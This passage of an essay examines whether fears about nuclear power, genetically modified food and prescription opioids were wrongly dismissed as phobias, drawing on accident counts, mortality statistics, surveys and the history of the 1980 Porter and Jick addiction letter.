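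Some of the reasons were mathematical. To estimate the chance that two systems would fail together, the team had often calculated two extremes, the chance if the failures were independent and the chance if one always caused the other, and taken the square root of their product. If each system fails one time in 1,000, the extremes are one in a million and one in 1,000, and the method gives about one in 32,000. Nothing about the pumps or cables justifies that answer over any other between the extremes. Lewis and colleagues called the method incorrect. They found it, along with a second mistake, in the analysis of earthquakes, and were not convinced that earthquakes and fires added as little to the risk as the study had concluded.

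But the study also made little allowance for operators who improvise, which Lewis and colleagues thought made it too pessimistic. A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975 illustrates both problems. It burned through control cables and disabled several safety systems at once, a common-cause failure of the kind that fault trees handle badly, but the staff found another way to cool the reactor.

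The reviewers disliked the executive summary most. They wrote that it was written for the public in a soothing tone, and that it understated both the consequences of accidents and the uncertainty about their probability. Several critics of the draft had asked the team to label the deaths in its graphs as early deaths, but the team had not done so.

Not everyone accepted that the study was so unreliable. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety*, prepared by a consulting firm, argued that the study had most likely overstated the risk by a factor of 12. EPRI is the Electric Power Research Institute, which electricity companies fund. But the paper also held that the study's error bars were too narrow by a factor of 13, so the industry's own reviewers agreed with Lewis and colleagues' main criticism. *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper named after the study's official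 number, reports a milder view from EPRI, that the error bars were perhaps too narrow but not necessarily "greatly" so.

In a statement its chairman sent to Congress on 18 January 1979, the NRC withdrew any past endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer regarded the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable (Hendrie, 1979). The commission still supported the method, and told its staff to use it for comparing one design or accident sequence with another. For a short time, then, the NRC in effect had no official estimate of how likely a serious accident was.

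### Three Mile Island

Ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The pumps that fed water to its steam generators stopped, pressure rose, and a relief valve opened as it should have but then stuck open. A light in the control room showed that the signal to close the valve had been sent, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. The system was losing water, but they thought it held too much, so they cut the emergency cooling from 1,000 gallons a minute to under 100. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that the core would have survived despite the stuck valve if the operators had left the emergency cooling alone.

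The same type of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, and the operators there had made the same mistake. That reactor was running at 9% of its power, so the fuel was not damaged. An engineer at the manufacturer warned in a memo that at full power it could well have been, but nobody passed the lesson on to other plants.

This was a small leak made worse by human error, the kind of accident that Rasmussen's team had identified as a leading danger. The President's Commission said that, on the study's own figures, an accident like this one "should have been expected" in the 400 or so reactor-years that American plants had run by then. It seems to have meant the study's odds for small leaks. At the study's estimate of one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of a meltdown in 400 reactor-years was only about 2%, so the accident alone doesn't show that the 1975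 estimate was wrong. The accident improved the study's reputation, because the study had identified the right weakness while the NRC was focused on other risks.

The accident did the public almost no physical harm. The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* gives the average extra dose to the two million people nearby as about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray. People could emphasize either that a reactor had melted down, which officials had long described as next to impossible, or that the meltdown had killed nobody.

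### "Nuclear phobia" and "radiophobia"

The psychiatrist Robert DuPont took the second view. He ran a phobia clinic in Maryland and had been the first director of the National Institute on Drug Abuse. In the FRONTLINE interview *Dr. Robert DuPont*, he recalled that a journalist had asked him to watch 13 hours of network television news about nuclear power, covering 11 years. He noticed that the stories were nearly all about things that might have happened. His patients reasoned in the same way about lifts and aeroplanes. They kept asking "what if", and facts did not stop them. The Media Institute, a Washington organisation that criticised press coverage of business, published his diagnosis in 1980 as *Nuclear Phobia*.

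The New Zealand newspaper Press reported in *Nuclear fear a phobia* (1984) that the US Energy Department had agreed to pay DuPont $85,000 to find out whether the fear of nuclear power could be overcome. DuPont told the newspaper that the fear was irrational and persisted despite the industry's remarkable safety record.

DuPont described the fear well. He said that people dread nuclear power because its accidents would be concentrated, someone else controls the risk, they find it unfamiliar and they don't think they need it. The Oregon psychologists had found something close to this in their surveys. But DuPont drew a clinical conclusion from it. A person with a phobia of lifts already knows that lifts are safe, so no argument about lifts will help her. Her therapist can concentrate on the fear because the facts are settled. In 1980 the facts about reactors were not settled. Rasmussen had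 spent three years and about four million dollars on the same question that frightened people, "What if a reactor melts?", and the NRC had just disowned its own estimate of the risk.

There is little evidence that opponents of nuclear power in general thought like phobic patients. Levi and Holder (1986), in *Nuclear Power*, tested the idea by giving 210 students a questionnaire about the Diablo Canyon plant in California. Students who accepted nuclear power tended to be less concerned about the environment and to believe the experts who called the plants safe. The dispute therefore looks more like one about whom to trust, though a sample of students is weak evidence about the whole public.

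Soviet officials and doctors used a similar word, "radiophobia", after a reactor at Chernobyl in Ukraine exploded in 1986. People across the region complained of tiredness, headaches and heart trouble, and the officials blamed fear of radiation. They were partly right. Most of these people had received small doses, and the Chernobyl Forum, a group of UN agencies and governments, concluded in 2005 that the accident's largest public health problem was its effect on mental health.

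Chernobyl also gave children thyroid cancer. An international team organised by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reported in 1991 that it had found no illnesses it could attribute directly to radiation, although it warned that thyroid tumours might increase later. They were already increasing. In 1992 doctors from Belarus wrote in *Nature* that cases in children there had risen from a handful a year to 55 in 1991. The UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) later estimated that radiation had caused about a quarter of the nearly 20,000 thyroid cancers diagnosed up to 2015 in people who were under 18 at the time of the accident. Most of these patients survived. A mother in Gomel who worried about her child's thyroid in 1989 had good reason to, and "radiophobia" was a poor reason not to examine the child.

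DuPont applied his diagnosis again during the Fukushima accident. In NPR's *Fear Dominates Discussions On Nuclear Power* (2011), broadcast eleven days after the earthquake, he said that Americans were reacting far out of proportion, and mentioned Californians who were taking potassium iodide to protect their thyroids. He was right about the reaction in California, but by then three reactors had melted down.

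### Counting the accidents

The count that DuPont and his critics lacked is now possible. Five commercial power reactors have suffered severe core damage: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. The IAEA's *Age Distribution* lists the ages of operating reactors, which add up to about 13,500 reactor-years. The 200 or so permanently closed reactors ran for roughly another 6,000, for a world total of around 20,000. At the 1975 rate of one meltdown in 20,000 reactor-years, about one should have happened by now.

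The difference between that and the actual record depends on what one counts. The last column of the table gives the chance of at least as many accidents as were counted if the 1975 rate were correct.

| What is counted | Number | Reactor-years (rounded) | Observed rate | Number expected at 1 in 20,000 | Chance of at least this many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged reactors, worldwide | 5 | 20,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 | 0.4% |
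| Accidents, worldwide | 3 | 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 | 1 | 8% |
| Accidents, ordinary-water-cooled types like those in the study | 2 | 15,000 | 1 in 7,500 | 0.75 | 17% |
| Accidents, United States | 1 | 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 0.25 | 22% |

The first row exaggerates the case against the study, because its percentage assumes that the reactors failed independently, but one tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima. The second row is fairer and suggests that meltdowns have been about three times as frequent as Rasmussen's team estimated, though with only three accidents the difference could be due to chance.

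The third row leaves out Chernobyl, because defenders of the industry object that no Western country would have licensed a reactor of that design, which had no proper containment building. That objection doesn't apply to Fukushima, whose reactors were of an American design. Two of the three that melted were the same type, and had the same kind of containment, as the reactor at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania that Rasmussen's team had used as a model. The difference was the site. In 2008 the owner's engineers had calculated that a tsunami of more than 15 metres could reach the plant, which was built to withstand less than 6, and the company had not acted on the calculation.

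The record looks worse if partial fuel melts are also counted. These happened in several early reactors, including Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966 and two at Saint-Laurent in France, in 1969 and 1980. On the other hand, operators and regulators learned a great deal from Three Mile Island, and no power reactor has suffered severe core damage since 2011. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counted 3 to 5 core-damage events in the 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years up to then, while a cautious modern estimate of one per 10,000 reactor-years would have predicted about one. The years since then have narrowed that gap.

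Meltdowns are rare, so researchers can get more data by studying lesser accidents as well. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) did this with a database more than three times the size of those that rely on the IAEA's severity scale alone. According to the paper, the IAEA doesn't publish a history of its ratings, so researchers have to assemble one. Even a good history of other plants may be of little use in judging the risk at a particular one, since each reactor is different, and some experts think that nobody can assign a risk to a single plant at all.

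The older official belief is still implausible. If the true rate had been one in a million per reactor per year, the chance of three or more meltdowns by now would be less than one in 700,000. The industry consultants' correction is also implausible. If the 1975 figure had been too pessimistic by a factor of 12, the chance of three accidents would have been about one in 11,000. In a 1990 reassessment of five plants, the NRC itself advised caution about any calculated core-damage rate below one in 100,000 per reactor per year, because such calculations might leave things out.

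The study did worse on how severe an accident could be. Its summary put the odds of an accident that would force people to leave 20 square miles at one in 100,000 per reactor per year. At that rate, there was about a 2% chance of two or more such accidents by now, and two have happened. It also gave 290 square miles as the largest area that people might have to leave. Japan's evacuation zones covered more than 400 square miles, and the zones around Chernobyl were even larger. Part of the difference comes from policy, because governments choose the radiation dose at which they order people out.

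The study also underestimated the risk of costly accidents. Its worst case for damage outside the plant was $14 billion, or $80 billion to $90 billion in today's money, with odds of one in a billion per plant per year. In 2023 the Japanese government estimated the cost of Fukushima, excluding dismantling the plant, at about 15 trillion yen, or roughly $110 billion.

People who thought that official estimates made serious accidents look too rare and too contained were therefore right, at least about the estimates they were given before 1975 and, after that, about the land and money at stake. Many of them were wrong, though, to think that nuclear power killed large numbers of people.

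### Counting the deaths

The usual measure of how deadly an energy source is is deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, which is roughly what 150,000 people in a rich European country use in a year. Hannah Ritchie of the website Our World in Data puts the figure at 24.6 for coal, 18.4 for oil, 2.8 for gas and 0.03 for nuclear power, which is about the same as wind and solar. Most of the deaths from coal come from air pollution. The nuclear figure includes about 430 deaths from Chernobyl and about 2,300 from the evacuation at Fukushima.

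Chernobyl's death toll is disputed. In 2005 the Chernobyl Forum estimated that up to 4,000 of the most exposed people would eventually die of cancers caused by the accident. In 2006 Elisabeth Cardis and colleagues estimated about 16,000 deaths across Europe by 2065, and a report for a Green member of the European Parliament put the worldwide toll at 30,000 to 60,000. Nobody can count these deaths individually, because the cancers would be indistinguishable from hundreds of millions of others. But even if Chernobyl killed 60,000 people, nuclear power has caused about 0.64 deaths per TWh, nearly forty times fewer than coal.

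Radiation from the Fukushima accident seems to have harmed very few people. UNSCEAR's most recent full assessment, published in 2021, found no documented health effects among residents that it could attribute directly to radiation, and judged that future effects were unlikely to be large enough to detect. Doctors did find more thyroid cancers than usual among the prefecture's children, but UNSCEAR put this down to a screening programme so sensitive that it picked up tumours nobody would otherwise have noticed. Some epidemiologists dispute this explanation. In 2018 the Japanese government accepted that radiation had caused one plant worker's fatal lung cancer.

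The evacuation was far deadlier. Officials in Fukushima prefecture have attributed more than 2,300 deaths to the hardships that followed the disaster, compared with about 1,600 killed directly by the earthquake and tsunami. Not all of these people had left because of the reactors, but most of the prefecture's evacuees had. Many were old and sick. Koichi Tanigawa and colleagues reported in the *Lancet* in 2012 that more than 50 hospital patients and care-home residents died during or soon after their evacuation, probably from cold, dehydration and the illnesses they already had. Shuhei Nomura and colleagues (2013) found that the death rate among residents of five nursing homes rose 2.7-fold after they moved.

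DuPont says in his FRONTLINE interview that the main harm nuclear power does to health comes from fear. His best evidence is Fukushima, where the evacuation itself caused deaths. But the officials who ordered people out didn't know how much worse the releases would get, and moving people quickly reduced their doses. Nomura and colleagues found that deaths varied greatly between nursing homes, and that the death rate in one of them did not rise, which suggests that how staff moved people mattered as much as whether they moved them. The Japanese parliament's inquiry blamed the confusion partly on regulators who had for years failed to prepare for a severe accident. Some of the evacuation deaths may therefore trace back to the belief that such an accident wouldn't happen.

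Fear also affects energy policy. Germany shut eight of its 17 reactors within months of Fukushima and the last three in April 2023. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha modelled German electricity production without the closures and found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power. In a 2019 draft, they estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. In the version published in 2022, they lowered their estimate of the total cost to society to 3 to 8 billion euros a year, still mostly from deaths. Pushker Kharecha and Makiko Sato (2019) estimated that Germany and Japan together could have prevented 28,000 deaths between 2011 and 2017 by cutting coal instead of nuclear power.

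Such estimates have weak points. They depend on models of how pollution kills, and the coal figure of 24.6 deaths per TWh comes from a study of European plants published in 2007, many of which now have better filters. A government could also have closed the reactors and the coal plants together, if it had been willing to pay for the replacement. Deaths per TWh also leave out the 160,000 or so people who left their homes around Fukushima, which is a real loss even for those who were not physically harmed.

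Still, these points don't make nuclear power as deadly as coal. Over all 20,000 reactor-years, nuclear accidents have killed between 0.14 and about 3 people per reactor-year, depending on the toll one accepts for Chernobyl. At 24.6 deaths per TWh, a coal plant that made the same electricity as an average reactor would kill roughly 120 people a year. Meltdowns may well have been several times as frequent as Rasmussen's team thought, but coal is still far more dangerous. Meltdowns would have to be at least forty times as frequent as they have actually been to reverse the ranking.

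So a German who thought in 2011 that experts had underestimated the chance of a meltdown had a stronger case than anyone who called her phobic. If she also thought that closing reactors while coal plants kept running would save lives, she was probably wrong, because coal has a higher death rate than nuclear power.

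## Genetically modified food: a fear the evidence did not bear out

Hundreds of millions of people have eaten genetically modified food since the mid-1990s, and nobody has confirmed a case of illness caused by the modification. People who called the fear of eating it exaggerated therefore have the independent evidence that a debiasing argument needs. But they often made the same argument against objections that had little to do with whether the food was safe to eat.

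Plant scientists genetically modify a crop by adding or altering particular genes in the laboratory, whereas traditional breeders cross whole plants and keep the best offspring. The first genetically modified food in American shops was a tomato that softened slowly, introduced in 1994. In 1996 Monsanto, a chemical and seed company, introduced soybeans that survive its weedkiller glyphosate, so farmers can spray a whole field and kill only the weeds. Exporters shipped the beans to Europe mixed with ordinary ones, and European shoppers could not tell which foods contained them.

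Critics feared that the new crops would cause allergies or slow poisoning and harm wildlife. The allergy worry had a sound basis. A seed company had moved a Brazil nut gene into soybeans to improve their protein, and in 1996 researchers reported that blood serum from people with nut allergies reacted to the beans. The company never sold the beans. The fear of poisoning had weaker support. In 1998 the biochemist Árpád Pusztai said on British television that modified potatoes had stunted the growth of rats, but reviewers for the Royal Society found his experiment too flawed to support any conclusions.

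Companies and many scientists attributed the alarm to ignorance and emotion. Monsanto ran advertisements in Britain in 1998 that read "Worrying about starving future generations won't feed them. Food biotechnology will." A year later its chief executive, Robert Shapiro, told a Greenpeace conference that the company had probably antagonised more people than it had persuaded. In 2015 Stefaan Blancke and colleagues, including Marc Van Montagu, a pioneer of plant genetic engineering, offered a psychological explanation. They argued that campaigns against modified food appeal to built-in intuitions, such as the sense that each living thing has an essence, which a foreign gene would contaminate.

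### What the safety evidence covers

The fullest review is *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), by a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. The committee examined more than 900 publications. It also heard 80 speakers and received more than 700 public comments, according to Food Tank, an American sustainable food organisation.

The National Academies committee examined the chemical make-up of the crops, feeding experiments, and the health of farm animals before and after farmers switched to modified feed. It also compared trends in cancer, obesity, diabetes, kidney disease, autism and food allergies in North America with those in western Europe, where people eat far less modified food, and found no difference that the food could explain. The committee found no substantiated evidence of a difference in health risk between the modified crops on sale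 and conventionally bred ones, though it acknowledged that subtle or long-term effects are hard to detect.

If modified food raised the rate of a common disease by 1%, a comparison of continents would not show it, because differences in diet, smoking and diagnosis affect recorded rates by much more than that. The comparison is evidence against a large effect, such as the epidemics of allergy or cancer that some campaigners predicted.

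European governments had a motive to look for harm, since they blocked new approvals from 1998 to 2004. In 2010 the European Commission summed up 25 years of research it had funded, covering 130 projects and more than 500 independent groups, and concluded that modified organisms are not in themselves riskier than the products of conventional breeding. In 2012 the French biologist Gilles-Éric Séralini reported tumours in rats that had eaten a glyphosate-tolerant maize for two years. He had used only ten rats of each sex per group, from a strain that often develops tumours anyway, and the journal retracted his paper. The European Union then paid for a two-year experiment on the same maize with larger groups. Pablo Steinberg and colleagues reported in 2019 that it had found no harm.

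ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026) describes a workshop for Philippine judges at which Nina Gloriani, a former dean of public health, said that data from 2016 to 2025 confirmed no adverse health effects. This more recent claim carries less weight because ISAAA promotes crop biotechnology, ran the workshop with an industry association, and does not identify the studies in its account.

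Feeding studies can't show whether a modified crop might one day do enormous damage to ecosystems or the food supply. Nassim Taleb, a writer on risk, and four co-authors argued in 2014 for severe limits on modified crops because such damage could spread worldwide, and years without a disaster cannot rule it out. But this argument about tail risk needs some reason to think that the danger is greater than with ordinary breeding, which also fills the world's fields with new and nearly identical plants. In 1970 a fungus destroyed about 15% of the American maize crop because most of it shared one conventionally bred trait.

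### Testing the diagnosis on opponents

In 2019 and 2020 the Pew Research Center asked people in 20 countries and territories whether genetically modified food is safe. The median share across these places was 13% for generally safe, 48% for unsafe and 37% for not knowing enough to judge. Among Americans the figures were 27%, 38% and 33%. In 2014 Pew had asked American scientists and the American public a similar question, without suggesting "don't know" as an answer, and 88% of the scientists and 37% of the public called the food safe. That was the widest gap on any issue in the survey, including climate change and evolution, though some of it probably came from people with no settled opinion.

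In *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food*, Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016) tried to explain the gap. They surveyed 1,022 Americans and kept the 859 who passed two checks for careless answers. Of the 803 who then gave consistent answers, 64% opposed genetically engineering plants and animals. 71% of these opponents agreed that it should be prohibited "no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks". The researchers called this group absolutists and found that they reported more disgust than other opponents when they imagined someone eating a modified tomato or apple.

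If absolutists mean what they say, they go further than probability neglect, because neither the odds nor the size of the harm would change their minds. But an absolute rule is not necessarily a misjudgement of risk. When the same people answered the same questions about fishing that kills dolphins, 72% were absolutists about that too, and few critics would call them confused. They hold a moral rule, so a critic who disagrees has to make a moral argument.

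People may also say "no matter how minor the risks" without accepting, even for the sake of argument, that the risks are minor. Scott and colleagues found that perceived risk predicted support for legal restrictions far better than disgust did (standardised coefficients of 0.55 and 0.12). Gray and Schein (2016) reanalysed the data in *No Absolutism Here* and concluded that the absolutists' judgements mostly reflected the harm they expected, though the original researchers disputed this. Opponents who expect harm could in principle change their minds if shown evidence that there is none.

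In a pilot study, Scott and colleagues had some of 355 online workers rate ten arguments for genetically modified food before stating their views. Absolute opposition was 29% in that group and 35% among those who stated their views first, a difference that could be due to chance. A study of that size would miss a real drop of ten percentage points about half the time, so it is only weak evidence that arguments don't work.

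The role of disgust is also in doubt. Royzman, Cusimano and Leeman (2017), in *What lies beneath?*, pointed out that people call many things "disgusting" that merely bother them. When the researchers measured disgust as feelings of gagging or nausea, it had almost no relation to views on modified food. A tendency to feel "creeped out" by odd events did predict opposition, which they took as a sign of fear. They suggested that the original result might have come from a miscommunication between researcher and subject. Inbar and Scott (2018) replied with new data in which people reacted to modified food with more disgust than fear. Cusimano, Royzman and colleagues (2018), in *Measurement is the core disgust problem*, answered that the main feelings were worry and suspicion.

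The disagreement affects how well the diagnosis works as a debiasing argument. Nausea at a genetically modified tomato would be poor evidence about its safety, but suspicion of a new product can be reasonable when the buyer knows little about it and doesn't trust the seller.

Philip Fernbach and colleagues, in *Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods* (2019), tested whether opponents lack knowledge. They asked 501 Americans how strongly they opposed modified food and how well they understood it, then gave them 15 true-or-false questions on general science and genetics, such as whether electrons are smaller than atoms. The strongest opponents scored lowest and rated their own understanding highest. The result held when the researchers controlled for education and when they reversed the order of the questions.

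The differences were modest, however. On a knowledge scale running from −45 to 45, the expected score was about eight points lower for extreme opponents than for people with no opposition, and strength of opposition accounted for only about 4% of the variation in scores. In France and Germany the strongest opponents also felt most knowledgeable, but the drop in their actual scores was too small to distinguish from chance. Fernbach and colleagues also reanalysed an older European survey and did find the drop in 20 of 25 countries.

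Claire Robinson (2019) wrote in *Are GM food opponents stupid?*, published by the campaign group GMWatch, that the paper seemed to confirm the industry supporters' low opinion of their critics. The paper does support the claim that many opponents overestimate how well they understand the science. But people can ask whether a regulator is independent without knowing the size of an electron, and the test had no questions on how governments approve crops or who owns the crops.

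### Golden Rice

Exaggerated fear of modified food does harm, and Golden Rice is the clearest example. The body makes vitamin A from beta-carotene, which white rice lacks, and children short of the vitamin can go blind or die of infections. In 2000 the biologists Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer reported engineering rice to make beta-carotene in the grain. The Philippine Rice Research Institute (PhilRice), a government body, later developed it for farmers with the International Rice Research Institute (IRRI). According to IRRI's *Philippines approves Golden Rice for direct use as food and feed*, vitamin A deficiency among young Filipino children rose from 15.2% in 2008 to 20.4% in 2013 despite supplements and nutrition education. The developers intended the rice to supply 30 to 50% of the average vitamin A requirement of young children and pregnant women.

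Campaigners opposed golden rice throughout its development, and in 2013 protesters tore up a trial field in the Philippines. The economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that delay had led to the loss of at least 1.4 million years of healthy life in India over the previous decade. They in effect treated the rice as ready by the early 2000s, but its developers were still trying to raise its beta-carotene content then and later had trouble getting good yields, so opponents were responsible for only part of the delay.

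Their effect is easier to see after 2018. By then, regulators in Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States had judged the rice safe to eat, according to USDA's *Philippines First in World to Approve Golden Rice for Propagation* (2021). The Philippines approved it as food in December 2019 and for commercial planting in July 2021. In October 2022, Journal News reported, petitioners led by MASIPAG, a network of farmers and scientists, asked the Supreme Court to stop it. The Supreme Court passed the case to the Court of Appeals, which revoked the planting permit on 17 April 2024 and ordered PhilRice to stop commercial propagation.

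The appeal judges cited a lack of "full scientific certainty" about environmental effects, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025). They also referred to "perceived threats" to the constitutional right to health, the *Inquirer* reported. PhilRice appealed to the Supreme Court after the appeal judges modified their decision that August. The court was still reviewing the case in December 2025, and the ban remained in force. Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (2026) mentions "Supreme Court rulings" on Golden Rice, but the court seems not to have issued a final judgment, and the description fits the 2024 appeal decision better.

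No new food could be proved safe with full certainty. Sunstein's objection to strong precautionary rules applies here, because keeping Golden Rice out of the fields also carries a risk, vitamin A deficiency, which doctors can measure. Nobody knows how many children the ban has harmed, because too few families have eaten the rice to show how much it would help.

### The question the public had not asked

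Some critics of modified crops also made predictions unrelated to food safety, and one of the main ones came true: farmers who sprayed the same weedkiller every year would breed weeds that survived it. In 1997 scientists at Monsanto argued that weeds were unlikely to evolve resistance to the weedkiller glyphosate, partly because the company had found it very hard to engineer resistant crops. Within a few years resistant horseweed was growing in American soybean fields, and dozens of weed species worldwide now have resistant populations. The National Academies committee, which found no extra danger in eating the crops, called evolved resistance a major agricultural problem.

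Others objected to corporate power. Monsanto patented its seeds, made farmers sign contracts not to replant what they harvested, and took some of them to court. Studies of rats can't show whether that is fair. The objection can still be misapplied. In April 2026 the Philippines approved a rice with extra iron and zinc, and a MASIPAG officer told Davao Today that crops like it would replace traditional seeds with ones that corporations own. But two public bodies, PhilRice and IRRI, developed this rice. MASIPAG also argued that malnutrition comes from poverty and low wages, and that governments should tackle those directly. That is a claim about policy, and a bias about risk doesn't explain it.

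The best evidence on trust comes from a European Union project called Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe (PABE). Claire Marris, Brian Wynne and two colleagues ran 55 focus groups in Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and also interviewed officials, scientists, companies and campaigners about what the public thought. In their 2001 report they compared the focus groups with the interviews and listed ten "myths" that the professionals held about the public, including that people opposed modified food because they didn't know the science, that they demanded zero risk, and that sensational media had misled them.

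Focus-group members got some facts wrong, but their main worries did not depend on the mistakes. They accepted that life involves risk. They asked why anyone needed these crops, who would benefit, who had decided to develop them, and whether regulators had the power to control large companies. Many expected long-term effects that no one could predict, and they distrusted officials who claimed otherwise. Officials often blamed this distrust on mad cow disease, because British ministers had insisted that beef was safe until 1996, when they announced that the disease had probably spread to people. The focus groups saw the ministers' conduct as normal for a government, so similar reassurances were unlikely to win them over.

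Wynne had seen something similar after Chernobyl. In 1986 the British government restricted sheep sales in Cumbria, in north-west England, and its scientists said the contamination would soon pass. They had assumed the wrong kind of soil. Caesium stayed available to plants in the peaty uplands, and the last restrictions ended only in 2012. Farmers who doubted the experts' confidence were right, though few could have explained the chemistry.

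Fifty-five focus groups can't show how common a view is, and Wynne had criticised the idea of an ignorant public long before he ran them. American data also point the other way. In one of the studies by Fernbach and colleagues, 73% of people with some concern about modified food gave safety or health as their main reason, and the strongest opponents were especially likely to do so. However, participants had to choose one reason from a short list that did not include distrust of regulators, so someone who doubts that regulators check food properly would sensibly choose "food safety".

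Safety reviews were the right evidence for people who feared toxins or allergies, and the findings were largely reassuring. People who asked who would benefit needed other evidence, some of which came from the National Academies committee. Its chairman, Fred Gould, told reporters that farmers were generally gaining, with less pesticide and slightly higher yields (Medical Xpress, 2016), although Food Tank noted that the committee found no definite link between modified crops and rising yields overall. Shoppers in 1990s Europe had little reason to expect to benefit from a soybean designed for American farmers, so even a small doubt about its safety could reasonably have put them off.

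## Prescription opioids: how caution was renamed "opiophobia"

Opponents of genetically modified food were mostly members of the public, and the people who called them irrational were mostly scientists. In the dispute over prescription opioids, the people accused of irrational fear were doctors.

Opioids are drugs that act on the body as morphine does, such as heroin, oxycodone and fentanyl. They relieve severe pain, but too much can stop a person's breathing. People who take them for weeks usually become physically dependent, so they fall ill if they stop suddenly. A smaller number become addicted and use the drug compulsively even when it harms them. American doctors had learned from experience to fear addiction. The historian David Courtwright has shown that in the late nineteenth century most Americans addicted to opiates had started on morphine or opium from their doctors.

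In 1983 John Morgan, a physician and pharmacologist in New York, and his co-author David Pleet called doctors' caution about prescribing opioids "opiophobia". Two years later, in *American Opiophobia*, Morgan argued that doctors undertreated severe pain because of an irrational and undocumented fear that their patients would become addicts. Robert DuPont had also called fear of reactors a phobia, in *Nuclear Phobia* in 1980.

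### The pain was real

Morgan had identified a real failure. In 1973 the psychiatrists Richard Marks and Edward Sachar interviewed 37 hospital patients who were taking opioids for pain. They found 32% still in severe distress and another 41% in moderate distress. Many of the doctors they surveyed prescribed doses too small to work and exaggerated the danger of addiction.

Cancer patients suffered most. *No Relief in Sight*, published in Reason magazine, quotes Kathleen Foley, who ran the pain service at Memorial Sloan-Kettering Cancer Center in New York, on patients who considered suicide or asked for help in dying because nobody had controlled their pain. It also describes a 78-year-old woman with spinal disease who tried to kill herself four times before a doctor gave her enough medicine. *Prisoners of Pain* (Yeoman, 2005) reports that in 2001 a California jury awarded $1.5 million to the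 relatives of a man with lung cancer whose doctor had undertreated his pain.

Addiction hardly matters for a man with weeks to live, but supporters of this argument extended it to people with bad backs and arthritis, who might take the drugs for decades. The best known of them was Russell Portenoy, a young colleague of Foley's. In 1986 he and Foley published a paper on 38 patients with chronic pain not caused by cancer, and reported that only two had trouble with the drugs, both of whom had abused drugs before. *A Pain-Drug Champion Has Second Thoughts* (Catan and Perez, 2012) describes how Portenoy later lectured that doctors were forsaking a "gift from nature" out of "opiophobia", and that fewer than 1% of opioid users became addicted.

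### Four cases in 11,882 patients

The 1% figure came from "Addiction Rare in Patients Treated with Narcotics", a five-sentence letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine* of 10 January 1980. Hershel Jick, a doctor at Boston University, kept a database of the drugs that hospital patients received. He and Jane Porter searched the records of 39,946 patients, of whom 11,882 had received at least one opioid. Among those with no history of addiction, they found four reasonably well documented cases of addiction and considered only one of them major.

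Four cases in 11,882 patients is about one in 3,000, but that rate counts a patient who received a single injection the same as one who took opioids for weeks. Hospital staff controlled the doses, and nobody followed the patients after they went home. Porter and Jick could find only the cases that doctors or nurses had written down. Only about 450 of the patients had taken oxycodone.

Jick's records covered only the time that patients spent in hospital, so they would have looked much the same whether a year of opioids at home addicted one patient in ten or one in 10,000. Although the letter was decent evidence against withholding morphine on a ward, it was almost no evidence about the risk of addiction from taking pills at home for a year.

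Leung, Macdonald and colleagues (2017), in *A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction*, found 608 articles that had cited the letter by March 2017. Of these, 439 (72.2%) used it to support the claim that people who take opioids for pain seldom become addicted, and 491 (80.8%) did not mention that the letter's patients had been in hospital. Eleven other letters that the journal published at about the same time had a median of 11 citations. CBS News quoted one article that claimed pain patients with no history of abuse were "literally at no risk for addiction". *Time* called the letter a "landmark study" in 2001. Some of the writers who cited the letter may never have read it, since the journal did not put its full archive online until 2010.

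Better estimates for chronic pain are much higher, though they vary widely. In 2015 Kevin Vowles and colleagues pooled the available studies and put the average rate of addiction at 8 to 12%. *Pseudoaddiction* (Greene and Chambers, 2015) cites a review with estimates from 0 to 50%. At the low end, a 2010 Cochrane review by Meredith Noble and colleagues found signs of addiction in only 0.27% of long-term patients, but many of its studies had excluded people with a history of drug abuse. Among a million people taking opioids for chronic pain, about 340 would be addicted at Porter and Jick's rate, compared with 80,000 to 120,000 at the rate Vowles and colleagues found.

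The people who accused doctors of opiophobia called them irrational before having a sound estimate of how often long-term patients became addicted. The addiction rate they then cited as proof came from a different population, people who had received opioids in hospital.

It is harder to say how much damage the letter itself did. Leung and colleagues believe that it contributed to the crisis by easing prescribers' worries, but a citation count doesn't show what family doctors read. William Becker, a doctor at Yale, argued in the *BMJ* in 2017 that the letter alone was unlikely to have had a profound effect on care. He also blamed the crisis partly on cognitive bias, which he said had made doctors too trusting of the drugs, whereas Morgan had blamed irrationality for making doctors too afraid of them.

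### A warning sign becomes a reason to raise the dose

Some patients already taking opioids began to behave like addicts, and here too a new word, "pseudoaddiction", helped to explain the worry away. In 1989, David Weissman and David Haddox's *Opioid pseudoaddiction* described a 17-year-old with leukaemia, pneumonia and chest pain. According to Greene and Chambers' summary of the case, the hospital at first gave him 5 mg of intravenous morphine every four to six hours, on request. After a few days he was asking for doses early, asking for particular drugs by name, and moaning and grimacing. Weissman and Haddox concluded that his doctors had caused this behaviour by undertreating his pain. They advised doctors to trust such patients' reports of pain and to give adequate doses on time.

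For a boy with leukaemia this was good advice. Slate Star Codex's *Against Against Pseudoaddiction* (2019) defends the concept, and the basic observation is hard to dispute, since anyone in severe pain who knows which drug works will ask for it. But it is difficult to tell such a patient from an addicted one.

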